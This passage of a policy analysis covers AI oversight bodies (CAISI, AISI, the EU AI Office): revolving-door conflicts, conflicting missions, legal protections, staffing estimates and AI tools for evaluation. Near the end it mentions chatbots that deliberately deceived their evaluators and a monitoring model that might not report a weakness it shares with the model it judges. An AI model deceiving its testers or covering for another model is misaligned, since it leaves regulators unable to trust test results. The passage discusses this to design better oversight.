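Such moves are common in other fields. *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation* (Kanter and Carpenter, 2023) found that 15% of people appointed to the US health department between 2004 and 2020 came directly from industry, and 32% left for industry jobs. These figures don't show that anyone made a biased decision. An official who hopes to work in industry might go easy on a future employer, or might try to impress it by being thorough. People who have worked at AI companies know where faults are likely to be, and an AI oversight body that refused to hire them would have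 few candidates left.

Rules can limit the conflict. Officials may have to sell their shares when they join, stay out of decisions about a former employer or one they are talking to about a job, and wait before taking certain jobs after they leave. Selling shares can be very expensive. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, gave up his stake after joining AISI. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

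Waiting periods are harder to design for AI than for banking. A bank examiner who cannot join one bank can join hundreds of others. AISI tests nearly every leading model, so banning its testers from joining any company whose models they had examined would rule out almost the whole frontier industry. Few people would take a job on those terms unless the government paid them while they waited. Six months' pay at AISI's top rate would cost £72,500 per person, which seems reasonable for testers who know a company's weaknesses.

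Mahmood also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This might help an agency choose software, but it would be a poor way to staff a testing centre, because a reservist who works for an AI developer would be examining either their own employer or its rivals.

### Conflicting missions

A regulator's duties can conflict even if all its staff are honest. The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the rigs. It brought in an average of about $13 billion a year. In the Gulf of Mexico, it had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities.

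On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the agency regulating offshore drilling had come to put raising revenue ahead of its other aims. More drilling brought the government more money, and stricter safety rules could slow drilling. The agency's inspectors also lacked training in deepwater equipment, and it could not match oil companies' salaries for engineers. The case therefore can't show how much of the failure came from the conflict between revenue and safety and how much from a shortage of experts, though an agency that put revenue first had little reason to press for more inspectors.

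The government moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010 and divided leasing from safety a year later. Congress had made a similar change in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1996 it removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's main duties. But FAA managers still overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour years later, so changing an agency's mission does not guarantee that its managers will act differently.

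The US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, exists largely to help American business. The centre does not earn money when a company releases a model, so its conflict of interest is milder than the drilling regulator's, but it must defend American developers against foreign rules as well as test their models. Supporters of the arrangement point out that NIST, the centre's parent agency, has no power to punish anyone, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Senator Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, called the centre's experts a "trusted resource" for American developers and praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons are useful to buyers, but a centre that politicians value for exposing the weaknesses of Chinese models may find it awkward to publish similar findings about an American one.

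Moving the centre might not remove the conflict. AISI belongs to a British department that also tries to attract AI investment, and the EU AI Office belongs to a part of the Commission that promotes European AI. An intelligence agency would have less reason to help the industry, but it would keep more secrets. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter was already drawing attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A separate agency would avoid both problems, but Congress would have to create it.

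### How CAISSI came to report to the White House

Collin Burns was the centre's director for four days in April 2026. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down*. The Commerce Department, however, said Burns was still going through the hiring process when it picked Chris Fall instead, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

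Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head and still held that role in November.

Meanwhile, control was moving to the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. According to a report by The Information, carried by CNA, the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

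There is a good case for bringing the testers closer to decision-makers. CAISI had tested Anthropic's models but had little part in the June decision to restrict them. If its officials had worked alongside the president's advisers, their results might have had more influence. Closer ties could also bring money. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", and he is better placed than a NIST official to get them. AISI's influence comes partly from similar ties to the prime minister, though unlike CAISI it still publishes some of its research.

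But influence that depends on one official can end when that official leaves. Cairncross lost his job less than six weeks after the October report. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the decision who said that he lacked the right credentials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, temporarily took over Cairncross's office, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the October plan is still in effect, Clayton is now one of the centre's two leaders, and he also has a presidential order to keep America ahead in AI.

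### Protections for an AI body

A fixed term protects a director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding or a former employer. It might have kept Burns in his job, but it would not have stopped Fall from resigning. This protection is weaker in the United States than it looks. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single head of the consumer finance regulator from dismissal by the president, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a nuclear commissioner with four years left in his term. Britain could give an AISI director firmer protection by law, although Parliament could later repeal that law.

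Multi-year funding makes it harder to punish a body by cutting its budget, and it lets the body offer lasting jobs. A levy set by law works even better because it does not need a new vote every year. Neither prevents a government from replacing the director or giving the staff different work. The nuclear regulator gets most of its money from industry, but the president still dismissed a commissioner and had it cap its fees.

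A law that establishes the body and defines its job would make the body harder to redirect. Mahmood wants Congress to pass one for CAISSI so that a future Democratic administration cannot impose its priorities on the centre, while Trump's critics want the centre protected from him. The same law would serve both groups, which may help explain why H.R. 9363 passed its committee unanimously. The law could also leave the promotion of American AI to another part of the Commerce Department, which would directly address the conflict between the centre's missions.

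A legal duty to publish would make it harder for politicians or companies to suppress findings. The law could require a short public summary of the results for every model tested, without details that would help an attacker. It could also let the director disclose when a superior has changed or withheld a finding, much as METR can when Anthropic removes something from its reports. H.R. 9363 would allow the centre's director to publish but not require it, so an administration could keep results secret if the director agreed.

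## How many people would a frontier AI regulator need?

A regulator that tested every major frontier model itself would probably need about 200 people, nearly twice as many as AISI has now. Most published proposals imply a staff of between 100 and 220. An estimate based on the regulator's tasks is about 230, with a plausible range from 90 to 400. Nobody has measured how long it takes to examine a frontier model thoroughly, so all these numbers depend on comparisons with other industries or on experts' guesses.

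### Scaling up from other industries

Stein and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with other industries. For each industry, they estimated how many public employees audited companies or supervised private auditors, and divided that number by the industry's annual revenue. They then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The table shows five of their industries. The last column uses $100 billion instead, a round figure for what frontier developers might now earn together in a year.

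| Industry | Public staff counted | Staff per $1 billion | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry | Staff for a $100 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.7 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 723 | 2,892 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.6 | 340 | 1,358 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 164 | 654 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | 5 | 19 |

One estimate, which doesn't give an exact number, is that the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI proved as dangerous as aviation or nuclear power and a few companies continued to dominate it. If the risks were more like those of accounting or radio devices, where private auditors do most of the auditing, the same method would give fewer than 30 public auditors.

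These ratios are less reliable than they look. The FAA's workforce plan did not show how many people did audits, so Stein and colleagues assumed that each office divided its staff evenly among its main tasks. They estimated that 1,822 of about 6,500 staff did audits.

The nuclear ratio is the least reliable. It divides the 36 people who oversee security at reactors by the $0.36 billion that, by the paper's estimate, American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity. That gives 100 people per billion dollars, not 67, so there seems to be a mistake. The choice of revenue figure is a bigger problem. Reactors earn about $35 billion a year from electricity, and using that figure instead gives about one person per billion. The estimate for a $25 billion AI industry would then fall from 1,667 people to 26.

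The method is even less convincing with an updated revenue figure. At $100 billion in revenue, the aviation ratio gives 2,892 auditors, four times as many as before. But an AI company can quadruple its revenue by selling the same models to more customers, without testers having to repeat their work. Stein and colleagues call their figures a "first, simplistic estimate" and acknowledge that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits.

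*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an AI licensing system modelled on the FAA's, gives another reason why staff need not grow as fast as revenue. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, so a regulator would have few applications to consider at once. The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for medical product safety, but the agency had around 30,000 products to oversee.

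Some of a regulator's work grows with the industry. More users mean more incidents and complaints, and richer developers can train more models. The number of regulated developers could also rise if the law covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that abilities that cost over $150 million to train in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then have to raise the threshold, check the weaker models more lightly, or hire many more people.

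### Proposals for Brussels and Washington

The EU AI Act entitles the EU AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process, but sets no number (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *AI Act Documents*). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice proposed 100 people for the office's safety unit and 200 for the whole team that implements the Act. The safety unit now has about 40.

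Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The two teams that now do most of this work have 72 people. Neither Christoph nor Gardhouse and colleagues break down the staffing proposals they report by task, so it is hard to tell whether 160 is too many or too few.

Gardhouse and colleagues compare the EU AI Office with METR, whose 30 staff almost exclusively study the risks from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The EU AI Office looks thinly staffed by comparison, because it has to cover all the risks and enforce rules as well. But METR also invents new ways of testing models, and a regulator could use some of these instead of repeating the research.

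The office's planned recruitment would close only part of the gap. Even if all 38 new staff reported by Fortune (2026) joined the two main teams, the teams would still be 50 people short of Pour Demain's target. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* puts the recruitment at 53, but these staff would also manage a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision. The office is also short of money. Transformer put its funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that AISI started with.

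In Washington, IFP estimated how many staff CAISI would need for each task the Trump administration had given it, after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations. It then compared the results with the staffing of AISI and similar bodies. It estimated that doing all the tasks would cost $84 million a year.

Nearly $25 million of this would pay for developing tests and standards. Another $14 million would go to running the tests and following AI progress at home and abroad, $10 million to sharing the findings and working with industry and other governments, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The rest covers support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP's percentages for these extras imply that $84 million would pay for about 185 people at $350,000 each.

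IFP also estimated the cost of a limited version at $26 million, enough for about 57 people. They could run basic tests for the most serious dangers but would have little time to work on international standards or help intelligence agencies follow foreign AI projects. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would pay for roughly this version. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how much better AI had become at hacking.

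Representative Obernolte told a House hearing in July 2026 that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reports. That amount would pay for about 220 people on IFP's assumptions. He did not give a detailed costing.

IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match AISI's share of its government's budget. That figure is a poor estimate of what the work requires, because testing a model takes the same effort in a large country as in a small one.

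None of the American figures includes staff to investigate companies or take them to court, because CAISI can do neither. A regulator with the EU AI Office's powers would need those people too.

The proposals on both sides of the Atlantic fall within a fairly narrow range, but they support each other less than they seem to. IFP compared its estimate with AISI's staffing, and others considering the question have probably looked at AISI too. If AISI had started with 300 people, the proposals might well have been higher.

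### An estimate from the tasks

Another approach is to start from the number of models. The figures here are assumptions for illustration. Suppose eight developers each release five major models a year, and the regulator tests every model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. Nine evaluators spend four weeks on each danger, including the time to adapt the tests and write up the results. The work comes to

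8 developers × 5 releases × 4 dangers × 9 evaluators × 4 weeks = 5,760 person-weeks a year.

One person works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, so the testing would take about 131 full-time staff. This is not far from IFP's estimate, in which the budget for developing and running tests would pay for about 109 people, though some of them would write standards or follow foreign developments.

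Five releases a year seems reasonable. Anthropic alone announced or released new leading models in April, June and September 2026, a rate of about six a year.

The number of evaluators needed is much less certain. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people each kind of test would take. If the danger was high, the specialists expected expert attempts to draw out a model's dangerous abilities to take 10 to 100 people for a month, and they gave the same range for studies of how people use a model and how it affects society. They expected standard benchmarks to take no more than five people for a week.

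Nine people per danger is therefore a cautious assumption. With 100 people per danger, the regulator would need 1,455 evaluators, which no government is likely to find. But the specialists gave their answers in early 2024, when they thought five people or fewer were doing some of these tests, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

Testing is only part of the job. The next table adds the other work and gives a low and a high case.

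| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases a year | 15 | 40 | 69 |
| Staff for testing models | 49 | 131 | 226 |
| Security inspection | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| Continuous supervision | 10 | 32 | 48 |
| Incident response | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Legal work | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Management and support | 10 | 26 | 45 |
| Total staff | 91 | 230 | 404 |
| Annual cost | $41 million | $104 million | $184 million |

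In the middle case, five inspectors spend six weeks reviewing each developer's security twice a year, and four people monitor each developer continuously. Ten people respond to incidents, enough to keep two on duty around the clock. The case assumes one manager or support worker for every eight other staff, which is in the middle of IFP's range. The cost estimates also use IFP's rates.

The low case covers the five companies, not counting the chipmaker Nvidia, that signed the White House Accord. In this scenario, each company has three releases a year important enough to test and two permanent supervisors assigned to it, the same number as an American nuclear plant.

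The high case covers all 29 companies that had signed the EU's code of practice by February, a count from *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). In this case, eight leading companies each release six major models a year, as Anthropic does, and the other 21 release one each. Each of the eight has six supervisors, the same number METR has at Anthropic.

The middle case costs almost exactly what Obernolte suggested, but this is largely a coincidence. Using six evaluators per danger instead of nine would remove 44 people from the testing staff alone. The table is more useful for showing how the staff would be divided. Testing takes more than half of the staff in every case, so the assumptions about testing affect the total far more than whether the regulator has 10 lawyers or 20.

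### What would change the total most

Testing models that developers use only internally could increase the staff needed more than any other change. If each developer had five such models a year, testing would need 262 people, and the middle estimate of total staff would rise from 230 to 377. The real increase would probably be smaller, because many internal models are early versions of ones that the regulator would test again before release.

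Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act already requires developers to notify the EU AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk. *Certified Safe* would require the regulator's permission before training starts. Officials would then monitor the training and agree with the developer on the tests the finished model must pass. The regulator would learn about dangers earlier, but each model would occupy its staff for months instead of weeks.

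Having private auditors do all the testing could cut the total almost in half. If officials repeated a fifth of the tests, 26 officials could replace the 131. With another 14 to license and supervise the auditors, the regulator would need about 127 people. Somebody would still have to find and pay the private evaluators, so this only works if auditing firms can hire people the government can't.

Staffing needs also depend on which tests the government delegates. Stein and colleagues suggest leaving benchmarks, company governance and most security audits to private firms, while officials handle the deeper tests for the most serious dangers. This would leave the government with most of the work. By their specialists' figures, benchmarks take at most eight person-weeks per model, compared with 144 for the four sets of tests in the middle case.

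How quickly the law requires testing to be done can affect staffing needs as much as the amount of work. Of 131 evaluators, about 111 are at work in an average week, enough to test three models at once with 36 people on each. That would just cover the 40 releases if they were spread evenly through the year. But if five developers released models in the same month, the regulator would need 213 evaluators to test them all without delay.

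If the law required results in one week instead of four, testing each model would take 144 people working at once, and two releases in the same week would require 340 evaluators on the payroll. Many of them would have little testing to do between releases. Some tests also can't start until others finish, so even 340 people might not be done in a week. A regulator would probably cut back on testing rather than hire that many people.

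Governments could save a lot of work by cooperating. If AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office each tested every model as thoroughly as in the middle case, they would need nearly 400 evaluators in total. Christoph reports that all three governments belong to an international network that is developing shared evaluation methods. Each could test for different dangers, but they would have to trust each other's results, and a government might not want to share what it had learned about hacking or weapons.

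### How much of the work could AI tools do?

AI tools could replace many evaluators, but there seems to be no study of how much staff time they save. An obvious use for them is reading a model's reasoning. IFP explains that a model's score can be misleading, so evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a task properly or by trying every possible answer, and whether it failed only because the question was faulty. METR and Redwood already used AI in this way when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

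The saving from AI depends on how much of their time evaluators spend reading. If they spend half of it reading and AI makes reading ten times faster, the regulator could need 72 evaluators instead of the 131 in the middle case. If they spend only a fifth of it reading, the regulator would still need 107, and even a tool that read everything instantly could not reduce the number below 105.

The tools also cost money. The AI analysis in that investigation cost about $400,000. If a regulator spent that much on each of 40 releases, it would spend $16 million a year, nearly three times what IFP's full budget allows for all computing. The same money would pay for about 46 evaluators, so the tools would save money only if they replaced more people than that. But a routine test may cost much less than investigating a break-in, and a regulator short of experts might choose the tools even if they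 saved no money.

AI tools that write software could also save a regulator's engineers a lot of time in building tests. *Certified Safe* notes that models master nearly all benchmarks within a few years, after which the scores no longer reveal much, so a regulator will probably have to keep building harder tests. IFP expects a good test to last for many years, letting engineers move on to other work once they have built the first set, but this seems too optimistic.

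A regulator can check a tool's work by sampling. Suppose a tool reads 10,000 transcripts and finds no problems, and staff then read a random 300 of them and find none either. Staff can be 95% confident that the tool missed problems in no more than about 1% of the transcripts. If each transcript takes an hour to read, one person can finish the sample in less than eight weeks, while reading all 10,000 would take more than five years.

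Checking a sample works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If five of the 10,000 transcripts showed the model deceiving its testers, the sample would have only a 14% chance of including any of them. To find out whether the tool can detect deception, staff would do better to plant examples among the transcripts and count how many it catches.

Making the tools independent is harder, because the most capable ones come from the companies the regulator supervises. *Certified Safe* suggests that more trusted developers could supply automated tests, so that only the regulator's senior staff would need rare expertise. But the same paper cites experiments in which chatbots deliberately deceived their evaluators. If a regulator used one of a developer's models to judge the next, both might have the same weakness, and the first might not report it. Using models from two rival companies,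 and having people read every transcript where the models disagree, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The regulator would also need secure computers to run the tools. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that commercial cloud services may not be secure enough for tests that use sensitive data or give officials deep access to a powerful model. AISI has priority access to Britain's national supercomputers, while the EU AI Office has no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs.

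Even good tools might not lead to a smaller staff. Gardhouse and colleagues cite AISI research from March 2026 which found that AI systems succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers gave them a larger computing budget. A short test with a small computing budget can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is. If AI freed half of the evaluators' time, a careful regulator might use that time to run longer tests.
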